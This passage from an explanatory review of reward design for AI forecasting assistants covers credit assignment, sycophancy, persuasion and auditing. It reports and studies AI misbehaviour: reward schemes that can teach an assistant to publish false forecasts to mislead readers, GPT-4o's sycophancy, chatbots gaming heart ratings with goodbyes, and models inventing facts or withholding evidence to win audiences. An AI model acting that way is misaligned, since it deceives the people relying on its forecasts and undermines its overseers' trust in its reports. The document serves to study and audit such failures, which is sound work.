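The experiment shows that a developer can reuse one outcome to score forecasts from several dates. Each forecast has its own correct probability, given the news at the time, and a proper score rewards that probability on average even though the outcome is the same. The experiment doesn't show that the model learned to revise its forecasts. In the main version, the model makes each forecast with no memory of earlier ones, so the extra dates work as extra practice questions. The version with one date had 1,028 questions and the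 full version had 3,965. Adding new events instead of new dates might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't test that.

Ye and colleagues also separated skill at finding evidence from skill at interpreting it. They saved the articles found by the original model and the trained one, AlphaBet, then asked models without search tools to forecast from them. Every model scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with AlphaBet's articles than with the original model's. With the same articles, AlphaBet beat the original by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that depends most directly on a proper reward.

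Some of the gain is possible without training. BLF, a method that makes an untrained model keep an explicit record of its beliefs as it searches, scored 0.671 with the same underlying model. But its forecasts were averaged over four attempts, which usually improves accuracy by itself.

An audience that already knows the market price should still ignore AlphaBet. Ye and colleagues report AlphaBet's log score minus that of the crowd's forecast on the same date. This difference is the impact score AlphaBet would earn from readers who start at the crowd's forecast and adopt AlphaBet's. It averages −0.40, which means AlphaBet gave the true outcome about a third less probability than the crowd did, on geometric average. The original model averaged −0.73. This is a hard comparison because AlphaBet works from a news archive and its instructions don't include the price, but it would face the same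 test under Hanson's rule.

### Which forecast gets the credit

A developer who rewards a series of revisions must also choose how to assign credit to each forecast. In reinforcement learning, an action's credit is the set of rewards the algorithm uses to determine whether to reinforce it. A forecast made in March could get credit for its own score alone or for everything the assistant receives until the question closes. If readers respond to the assistant, this choice can determine whether it learns to lie. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu (2026) asks developers to report which actions receive credit.

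If each forecast gets credit only for the reward on its own date, training produces a short-sighted forecaster. The calculation for a single revision then applies on every date, so the honest forecast has the highest expected reward. Even if a lie would increase later rewards, the forecast that contained it gets no credit for them.

Suppose the developer adds up the changes in log score and credits the total to every forecast in the series. If readers change their beliefs only in response to the assistant, the total depends only on the last forecast, so training reinforces a false March forecast as strongly as an honest one.

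If other people also influence readers between forecasts, giving a forecast credit for the whole series can teach the assistant to mislead readers. In the earlier merger-vote example, the false forecast of 25% gets credit of −0.418 for its own date but 0.730 for the whole series, while the honest 75% gets 0.131 either way.

Both designs use the same rewards and differ only in how they count them. Many training methods allow a middle option, which multiplies later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1. This works like the falling weights on later forecasts, so honesty earns the most in the merger example only if the factor is below about 0.48. A developer who sets the factor close to 1, as is common when early actions have delayed benefits, would train this assistant to publish 25%.

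Ye and colleagues built another version of AlphaBet that carries a notebook of its current beliefs, evidence and open questions from one date to the next. Good notes in March should improve the forecast in April, but the training algorithm credits the notes only with the March score. This version scored 0.630, no better than the 0.626 of the version without memory, and each training step took 2.3 times as long. Ye and colleagues suspect that the notebook didn't help because the notes get no credit for later forecasts, and they leave the remedy to future work.

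The remedy is safe if the developer adds up full scores instead of changes in score, because that sum rewards honesty on every date under the condition given earlier. The assistant can then get credit for useful notes without having a reason to lie. AlphaBet's stated objective is already this sum, although its updates credit each date separately.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides credit more finely, among the stages of research for a single forecast. Its system, DeepForecaster, periodically condenses its findings into a short statement of its beliefs and then starts a new stage. Another language model grades each stage on criteria such as the quality of the sources and whether the evidence supports a change in probability. The grader is not given the outcome. Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes arrive late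 and that rewarding them also rewards lucky guesses. In their sample, attempts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

They prove that grading by stage reduces noise in training without changing the expected update, assuming each grade equals the expected final reward at that point. Without that assumption, the reward is more like a reaction reward than a log score, because the system earns it by satisfying a judge, whatever happens in the world. Even so, the best version did well on 126 Polymarket questions, with a Brier penalty of 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the original model and 0.134 for the market price.

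The benefit of dividing the credit is harder to isolate. When the researchers graded each attempt as a whole, one training algorithm made the forecasts worse than the original model's and another made them better. But the models graded at each stage also used a different research procedure and had first practised on example transcripts. That preparation alone reduced the penalty to 0.162.

### Training on changes in log score

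None of these forecasting systems pays explicitly for a change in log score. AlphaBet and the models of Turtel and colleagues train on full scores, and DeepForecaster trains on grades. For a single date, however, the difference disappears. If all the attempts in a group start from the same audience belief, with log score s₀, then

(sᵢ − s₀) − average of (s − s₀) = sᵢ − average of s.

Subtracting the group average removes the starting score, so rewarding the change gives the same update as rewarding the log score itself. Ye and colleagues' run that trained on the log score without dividing is therefore equivalent, apart from the floor, to training on each date's change from the recorded market price. A false forecast can't move a recorded price, so the assistant has nobody to mislead, even if the developer credits the whole series. The far-sighted incentives return only when there are readers,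 real or simulated, who respond to the forecasts.

The starting score matters if each attempt's baseline is its own earlier forecast. An attempt that began from a bad forecast then gets extra reward for whatever it does next. If each forecast gets credit only for its own date, the extra reward averages out over many questions, but it adds noise and slows learning.

Researchers have trained language models on changes in log probability for other tasks. *RLP* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning that raises the log probability it gives to the next token (a word or part of one) in ordinary text, compared with predicting without the reasoning. *AgentOPSD* (2026) credits each step of a task with the change it makes to a running estimate of whether the attempt will succeed. The model succeeded on 89.1% of tasks in a simulated household when the method updated this estimate after each step, compared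 with 85.9% when it updated the estimate after every token.

The closest match to a series of revisions is a study of Twenty Questions. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they rewarded the model for the rise in the log of the probability it gave the secret word. They also rewarded it for winning. The larger model, with four billion parameters, won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for a model given credit only for the whole game and 13.3% before reinforcement learning.

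Auzina and colleagues reward rises in log probability but replace every fall with zero, because large negative rewards made training unstable. This is fairly harmless in their game, since the secret word is fixed and the model doesn't choose what belief to report. A forecasting assistant does choose, so its reward must not copy this feature. Suppose readers are at 50% and the assistant believes 60%. With falls set to zero, moving readers to an honest 60% gives an average reward of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.11, while moving them to 100% gives 0.6 ln 2 = 0.42. Moving readers from 50% to 20% and back would also give 0.92 if the event happened, whereas the full change in log score would be zero. A developer who needs to limit large losses should keep the negative rewards and restrict the forecasts. If forecasts and readers' beliefs both stay between 1% and 99%, no revision can gain or lose more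 than about 4.6.

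## What training on audience reaction has done to language models

Several developers have rewarded language models for what people do after reading the output, such as giving a thumbs-up, choosing a product or changing their minds about a policy. These are reaction rewards, because a given reaction earns the same reward whether or not the text is accurate. Few developers have rewarded a model for raising the probability that readers give to the truth. The experiments with reaction rewards concern chatbots, advertising and political argument, so they provide only indirect evidence about the distortions predicted for forecasts.

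### Ratings and hearts on live chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

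During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI also relied on user ratings when it decided to launch the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Choosing releases by popularity keeps part of the incentive to please users even when ratings aren't in the reward. OpenAI published no accuracy figures and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode doesn't show how much weight on ratings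 is too much.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied the weight given to user reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the Meta AI chatbot, rewarding it for helpfulness and safety, as scored by two other models, and for the predicted chance that a user would react to a message with a heart. They then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

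| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase means roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The increase came partly from the model's goodbyes. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes included a goodbye in every reply, and both versions trained on hearts produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

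Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts, as the earlier calculations predict for a small reaction reward. They also predict that the loss in helpfulness will grow with the square of the weight, or about ninefold, but it grew only about 3.6-fold. Han and colleagues suggest that more training on hearts leaves less of a fixed training budget for improving helpfulness. Part of the loss may therefore come from less practice at being helpful, even where the two goals don't conflict.

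Han and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy. Their model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. But it seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. A developer could predict readers' reactions to a forecast equally well and learn nothing about whether the forecast is right.

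Training can also improve a model's predicted appeal without increasing how much its audience engages with it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward was a prediction of which reply would be more engaging to trained annotators. Data on users' own behaviour was noisy, so the researchers used it mainly to select training examples. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The exception was version 12, whose replies beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time according to one predictor, the highest rate of any release, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. According to a second predictor, trained on internal conversations, the new replies won only 43.7% of the time. The researchers now treat a large gap between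 the two predictors, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

Some behaviour improved during training for engagement. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Annotators had also been labelling such replies and rewriting some of them, so the developer was correcting this fault directly. On a mathematics benchmark, version 7 scored 50.5%, against 68.0% for the baseline Llama model. But version 7 predates the public launch, and training of any kind on social chat might have had the same effect. Nie and colleagues give no measure of factual accuracy for the later versions, which increased engagement among the public.

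### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded only the audience's choice, but they also measured honesty. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from politicians' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each item, GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. A second method, which generally won more votes, also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments.

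Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the source material and flagged false or misleading ones. The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in audience choice | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
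| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

(The paper's abstract pairs some gains from one model or method with harms from another. Each row here describes a single trained model.)

False statements increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Some were small inventions. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

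The sales results are weak evidence. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, and misleading pitches rose by only about four for Qwen and three for Llama. Qwen's sales also hardly improved, so a gain in sales can't explain its extra errors. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Llama's social media posts, by contrast, became more popular and less often false, with about 23 fewer flagged posts per 1,024. El and Zou don't explain why. Llama began with far more false posts than Qwen, and the simulated readers may have disliked some of the errors, but the experiment can't confirm that. The same training raised the share of Llama's posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour from 0.98% to 1.37%, so a developer who monitored only one kind of harm could have drawn the wrong conclusion about this model.

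Real people may respond differently from GPT-4o mini. El and Zou checked this only for Llama's sales pitches, where people preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. Longer conversations seem harder to simulate. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared how simulated and real people changed their beliefs from one turn to the next. Language models with ordinary instructions scored 64 for human likeness, a simulator built on Bayesian updating scored 81, and a human reference scored 80. A developer who trains a forecasting assistant on simulated readers over many revisions should therefore check how those readers update their beliefs, because any mistakes the readers make become part of the reward.

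### Conversations that change people's minds

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told each model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

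To make AI replies more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a Llama model drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor chose one. This made the conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive on average, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The selection didn't change the Llama model, so an existing assistant could become less accurate without further training if a company showed users whichever draft seemed likely to influence them most.

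For models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, the same procedure added only 0.63 points of persuasion. This may be because these models wrote similar drafts, which left the predictor little to choose from.

More persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims. When the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, persuasion rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points. However, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. In the combination of model and methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, conversations averaged 22.1 factual claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

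The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims, but its persuasiveness did not change significantly. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims didn't predict greater persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A developer might therefore be able to penalise false statements without making an assistant much less convincing, though the researchers did not train a model that way.

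In one case, learning from the audience improved accuracy. Training Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. But it had no significant effect on persuasion (0.26 points), so it was hardly a successful use of audience reaction.

A newer method brings this kind of training closer to rewarding each revision. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a simulated listener whose underlying model stays fixed during training. After each turn, they derive three measurements of the listener's state from the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, and turn them into a reward for the persuader. A developer could use similar measurements to calculate an impact score by comparing the listener's probability with the outcome. When the measurements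 are used to reward persuasion alone, the persuader is rewarded for moving the listener whether or not the movement is toward the truth.

### From persuasion to probabilities

No published experiment appears to have trained or prompted a forecasting model on readers' reactions to its probabilities. Researchers have instead tried telling a model what its audience believes. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) added the human crowd's current forecast to the prompt and found no measurable improvement in how the models updated. The test offered no reward for moving the crowd, so it doesn't show whether such a reward would distort a forecast.

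The sizes of the effects above don't carry over to forecasts. El and Zou's models were not penalized for making things up, and Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each model a side to argue. A forecasting assistant chooses its own probability, and under a log score its expected score falls if it reports one it doesn't believe. Whether a reward for audience reaction outweighs that loss depends on how heavily the reward is weighted, and none of these experiments varied that weight against a score based on outcomes. Han and colleagues came closest, but their other rewards were also predictions of human judgements.

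The models won people over with habits that were correlated with approval or persuasion in the data, such as saying goodbye and packing in factual claims. A forecasting assistant usually publishes an explanation with its number, but a log score applies only to the number. Suppose readers start at 50% and the assistant honestly publishes 70%. An accurate explanation moves the readers to 60%, while a longer one full of doubtful claims moves them to 70%. If the developer scores the readers' beliefs, the assistant's expected reward is 0.061 with the accurate explanation and 0.082 with the doubtful one.

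The impact score therefore gives the assistant a reason to invent evidence for a forecast it believes. Scoring the published number removes that reason, because the explanation no longer affects the reward. But that score doesn't discourage false claims either, so the developer still needs a separate check on the explanation.

Rewarding a model for what readers believe can work well when the reward depends on the right answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help a reader answer a related question. They first taught it to express uncertainty by training it to imitate paragraphs that included confidence statements. To produce each paragraph, the original model answered the same request many times, and another language model combined the answers, stating confidence in each claim based on how often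 it appeared.

They then used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader read the paragraph and gave a probability to each possible answer, and the model's reward was the log of the probability on the correct one. If the paragraph leaves the reader 80% sure of the correct answer, the model gets −0.22. If the paragraph confidently supports a wrong answer and leaves only 5% on the correct one, the model gets −3.00. Subtracting the log score of the reader's prior beliefs would turn this reward into an impact score without changing which paragraph scores highest.

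The trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This held with both human and language-model readers, and on scientific and biomedical questions that differed from the training questions. So training on a reader's beliefs doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the reward may not explain all of the difference from El and Zou's results, because the models, tasks and readers also differed. The questions also had known answers, and the model wrote only once about each, so it had no chance to mislead a reader and later be rewarded for correcting the error.

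Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular reader. If that reader discounted stated probabilities, training would encourage the model to overstate its confidence, as would any reward based on readers' beliefs.

### A truth serum against sycophancy

An assistant that talks to its readers can also defer to their opinions. A shipping manager who insists there will be no strike might get a lower probability of one than a manager who asks neutrally. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, cite earlier findings that human raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. They tested a reward that uses neither ratings nor correct answers, derived from the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for survey questions whose answers nobody can check.

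The model sees a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion, and answers it 64 times. Each response includes a prediction of how many people would say "true", which the researchers use as a stand-in for the model's prediction about its own 64 answers. An answer earns

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share).

Suppose every response includes a prediction that 60% of responses will answer "true", but 75% do. Responses that answered "true" get ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22 and the others get ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.47. A second part of the reward scores the prediction itself, so each response loses 0.05 for predicting 60% instead of 75%. The reward favours answers that are more common than predicted. If the predictions already account for some responses copying the user, copying won't be more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a response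 that copies the user then has a lower expected reward than an honest one when the group is large enough.

SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, was trained on 800 questions and tested on 100 others. Adding the user's opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell by two points, which was not significant.

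Other models benefited less. On the same test, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size showed no significant improvement. A Phi-3 model improved significantly only with the instructions that asked for a prediction. Its later training checkpoints gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion, so the researchers had to choose an earlier one by hand, using the correct answers. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their positions longer on average, and the increase was significant for three of them. Mytsyk and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

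It isn't clear why the method works. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made SmolLM3 give the same answer to every question. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full method, even though that part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer. A simpler scheme called Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for matching another response when the answer is rare, also worked without asking for predictions. Two versions of a third scheme, which has stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups, did not significantly reduce sycophancy.

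For questions with known outcomes, a forecasting developer has little reason to use the truth serum. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, sycophancy fell about as much as it had with the truth serum, and accuracy under pressure rose by 17 points instead of 13. Supervised training on examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on the correct answer worked at least as well and used about an eightieth of the compute.

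The truth serum is more attractive for questions that resolve late or never. But Mytsyk and colleagues tested it only on fixed answers such as "true" and "false", so nobody knows whether it would keep a published probability steady under pressure. It also rewards the model for reporting its existing estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. If a false news report has led the model to treat a strike as certain, all 64 answers can agree on the mistake, and the reward does not push the model to correct it.

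## Testing a trained assistant's revisions

Training may not produce the behavior that a developer's chosen reward favors, so someone has to check what the assistant publishes. An auditor needs a record of every forecast with its date, the documents the assistant had retrieved by then, and the outcome. The published forecasts and outcomes are enough to test calibration, the predictability of revisions, and total movement. The auditor also needs the search logs to find withheld evidence, and has to run an experiment to learn whether the audience affects the forecasts.

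### Calibration on each forecast date

The auditor first chooses fixed dates, such as 30 days, seven days and one day before each question closes. Events that the assistant put at about 70% on a given date should happen about 70% of the time. If only 60% of them happen, the assistant is exaggerating or overconfident. The auditor should check each date separately, because an assistant that exaggerates in March and is honest in April can look nearly calibrated on average. Pooling the dates also makes the sample look larger than it is, since five forecasts of one event share a single outcome.

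A small sample can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Chai and colleagues report that DeepForecaster was right on all 26 questions where its confidence was above 90%. A model whose true accuracy at that level was 95% would get all 26 right about a quarter of the time. Qwen3.6 had more than 80% confidence in 42% of its forecasts but was right on only 77% of those. That suggests overconfidence, though it is based on about 53 questions.

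An auditor who repeats the check after every batch of resolved questions, and stops at the first bad result, will raise too many false alarms. Statisticians have designed tests that allow for repeated checking, and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* cites one by Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel for calibration.

Calibration doesn't measure how much information an assistant has left out. An assistant that forgets everything except the latest piece of news can be perfectly calibrated, although its forecasts will jump around for no good reason.

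### Whether earlier revisions predict later ones

If an assistant publishes 60% today but expects to publish 65% next week, it should publish 65% now. An honest forecaster's next revision should therefore average zero, whatever its past revisions were. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. Rises needn't be as likely as falls, because many small rises can balance a rare large fall. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) turned this idea into a test of whether revisions and final errors are uncorrelated with earlier revisions.

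An assistant's successive revisions are positively correlated if it releases its news in instalments, because one rise tends to follow another, and negatively correlated if it misleads readers and then corrects itself.

Human forecasters often fail this test. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments and found that forecasters responded slowly to news, as if they disliked large, sudden changes. A positive correlation in an assistant's record is therefore weak evidence that training on its reward led it to hold news back.

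The auditor can compare revisions with each other before any question resolves. If each question has only a few revisions, the auditor can pool them across questions. Clements (1997) proposes this in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* as a way to detect smaller correlations. The test must account for revisions usually being small when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. When the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin simulated honest forecasters, a simple correlation test that ignored this raised a false alarm 67% of the time.

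A related test compares each revision with the forecast it replaces. Suppose an assistant publishes 70% when it believes 60%, and 30% when it believes 40%, then corrects both. The first forecast falls by 10 points and the second rises by 10. The starting forecasts were 40 points apart, so the slope of revisions against starting forecasts is −20/40, or −0.5. An honest assistant has a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

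These tests do not detect a constant delay. An assistant that publishes every honest forecast exactly one week late makes the same revisions as one that publishes on time, and they are just as unpredictable from its earlier revisions.

### How much forecasts move in total

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, test the size of revisions. Add up the squared changes in a forecast, including the final jump to 1 if the event happens or 0 if it doesn't. For an honest forecaster who starts at p, the expected total is

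p(1 − p).

If a forecast starts at 50%, its squared revisions should add up to 0.25 on average. If it starts at 10%, they should add up to 0.09 on average. This holds whether the news arrives all at once or in many small pieces.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Uncertainty at a forecast a is a(1 − a). If the forecast moves from a to b, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b).

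An honest forecaster expects b to equal a on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Squared movement therefore equals the fall in uncertainty, on average, at every step. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so total squared movement must equal the initial uncertainty on average.

Suppose an assistant starts at 50%, and news then moves its belief to 60% or 40% with equal probability. If it reports honestly, the squared change is 0.01 for the first step and averages 0.24 for the jump to the outcome, for a total of 0.25. If it reports 70% or 30% instead, these become 0.04 and 0.25, for a total of 0.29. If it reports 55% or 45%, the total is 0.245.

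The table adds a second publication date, with no further news before the outcome. It shows what the assistant publishes after good news, and bad news produces the mirror image.

| Published on the two dates | Calibrated on the first date? | Does the first revision predict the second? | Expected total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% (honest) | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| 70%, 70% | No | No | 0.29 |
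| 55%, 55% | No | No | 0.245 |
| 55%, 60% | No | Yes, same direction | 0.245 |
| 40%, 60% | No | Yes, opposite direction | 0.29 |
| 50%, 60% | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| 50%, 50% | Yes | No | 0.25 |

A lasting exaggeration produces the same total as a false forecast followed by a correction, so the auditor needs the correlation between revisions to tell them apart. The two silent assistants in the last rows pass every test, because a forecaster who ignores a signal or reveals beliefs only on some dates produces the same series as an honest forecaster who received less news (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019 version).

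The test also misses any step that starts at exactly 50%, because 2a − 1 is zero there. In the example, all of the 0.04 excess comes from the jump between 70% and the outcome, so the test adds little to an ordinary calibration check. It is more useful when forecasts go through many revisions. A single question is sometimes enough to suggest that a forecast moved too much. Augenblick and Rabin show that an honest forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, which six swings between 20% and 80% would exceed. But no single question can prove that a forecast moved too little, because an honest forecast sometimes moves towards the right answer in tiny steps.

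For a quantity such as a price, the auditor also needs the assistant's stated variance, because without it any series of forecasts could be honest. If the commodity assistant publishes a forecast of $104 with a variance of 4, the squares of its revisions up to delivery, including the final error, should add up to 4 on average.

### When the evidence arrived and when the forecast moved

The auditor looks for withheld news by comparing when the assistant retrieved each document with when its forecast changed. One way to do this is to save the documents and have a separate copy of the model make a forecast from everything retrieved up to each date. In the port example, this copy would forecast 60% on Wednesday, when the assistant found the notice about the hall. If the assistant keeps publishing 30% until Friday, the two forecasts differ by 30 points for two days.

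A gap doesn't prove that the assistant was waiting for a better moment. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents, which forecast 330 events, searched an archive that stopped at the simulated date, and chose when to revise. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts only on the first day and then kept advancing the calendar. The scoring gave them a reason to update promptly, but they didn't do so until the researchers changed their instructions.

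A forecast can also change well after the evidence arrives because the model needs more reasoning to work out what the evidence implies. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent estimating whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by a deadline. Its probability fell by 37 points in a final round of reasoning, after it had decided that it had enough material. Some evidence may not change the reported probability at all. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models read sentences that made a claim more or less likely, and between 7% and 29% of the sentences, depending on the model, left the reported probability unchanged. The paper suggests that models may tend to report round numbers, which would hide small changes.

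The auditor should check which kinds of evidence the assistant's forecasts reflect late. Slow reading and rounding should delay all kinds. An assistant that has learned to withhold evidence to raise its reward should delay most when waiting is most profitable, for instance when a rival is about to publish a complementary signal.

If the assistant chose not to look for some evidence, that evidence won't appear in the logs. Comparing its forecasts with public news or a market price would help, but the assistant may not have access to the same sources. GPT-5.5's forecasts of Nepal's next prime minister slightly lagged the Polymarket crowd, and Goel and colleagues attribute this to an archive that was less up to date and contained no social media posts.

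### The same evidence with a different audience

An experiment can test for strategy more directly. The auditor gives the assistant the same documents each time and varies only the instructions about its audience. These can specify whether the forecast will go to a million readers or stay in a private log, whether readers trust the assistant completely or hardly at all, and whether a rival will publish tomorrow. None of this is evidence about whether a strike will happen, so the assistant's forecast shouldn't change.

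Readers' beliefs are harder to vary, because they can be evidence. An assistant told that its readers put the chance of a strike at 80% might reasonably suspect that they know something. *BASIL* (2025), a test for sycophancy, addresses this by asking for a probability first with no opinion shown, then with a third party's opinion, and then with the user's. A shift between the first two versions may reflect information in the opinion, while a further shift between the last two shows the effect of whose opinion it is. For a forecasting assistant, the auditor could attribute the 80% first to another service's readers and then to the assistant's own.

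Such experiments usually have too few cases. *BeliefScope* (2026) used 36 families of prompts to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure. Pressure shifted Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities by 0.76 in log-odds (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.22), while the estimated effect of evidence was close to zero. For Qwen3-8B, the intervals for both effects included zero. An uncertainty of ±0.45 in log-odds is about ±11 percentage points for a forecast near 50%, so an experiment of that size would miss most of the distortions that a small reaction reward produces.

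The experiment also misses exaggeration that has become a habit. If the assistant always had the same kind of audience in training, it may exaggerate even when no one will read the forecast. Its number then stays the same in every version, and only the calibration test will detect the exaggeration.

### Whether the number is what the assistant believes

A language model may not have a belief for its forecast to match. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden degree of belief from a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that its predictions are useful for highly capable models.

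The auditor can then check whether the published number reflects all of that belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability and a decision. If the number reflects everything the model is using, the decision shouldn't help predict the truth once the number is known. At the port, the auditor could ask the assistant for the chance of a strike and whether to reroute a ship. If, among forecasts of exactly 60%, strikes are more common when the assistant says "reroute", it is using information that the forecast leaves out.

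Evaluators can also compare the assistant's written reasoning with the forecast it publishes. Mytsyk and colleagues found that the reasoning in sycophantic responses often supported one conclusion, while the last line gave the opposite answer. A forecasting assistant that publishes 80% when its notes support 60% is suspect for the same reason. Agreement between the notes and the forecast is less reassuring, because training can also change the notes.

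### Errors that look like strategy

A forecaster with no reason to mislead anyone can fail these tests. Augenblick and Rabin applied theirs to 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people forecasting world events. These people were paid to take part regardless of their accuracy, yet their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. The probabilities from a baseball website's algorithm, which apparently just looks up how often teams won from similar positions, moved 7% too little.

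Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An auditor who averaged a forecaster's revisions across both kinds of evidence could find nothing wrong because the errors could cancel out, while one who looked only at revisions after weak evidence might conclude that the forecaster was exaggerating.

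Language models don't err in a consistent direction either. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how models' probabilities changed as they reasoned, using GPT-4o to extract the probability at each step. The slope of the changes against the starting probabilities was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. For forecasting questions it averaged 0.037, so a probability that started 10 percentage points higher rose about 0.4 points more with each step. Combinations with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which mostly elaborated on their first impressions without gathering new evidence.

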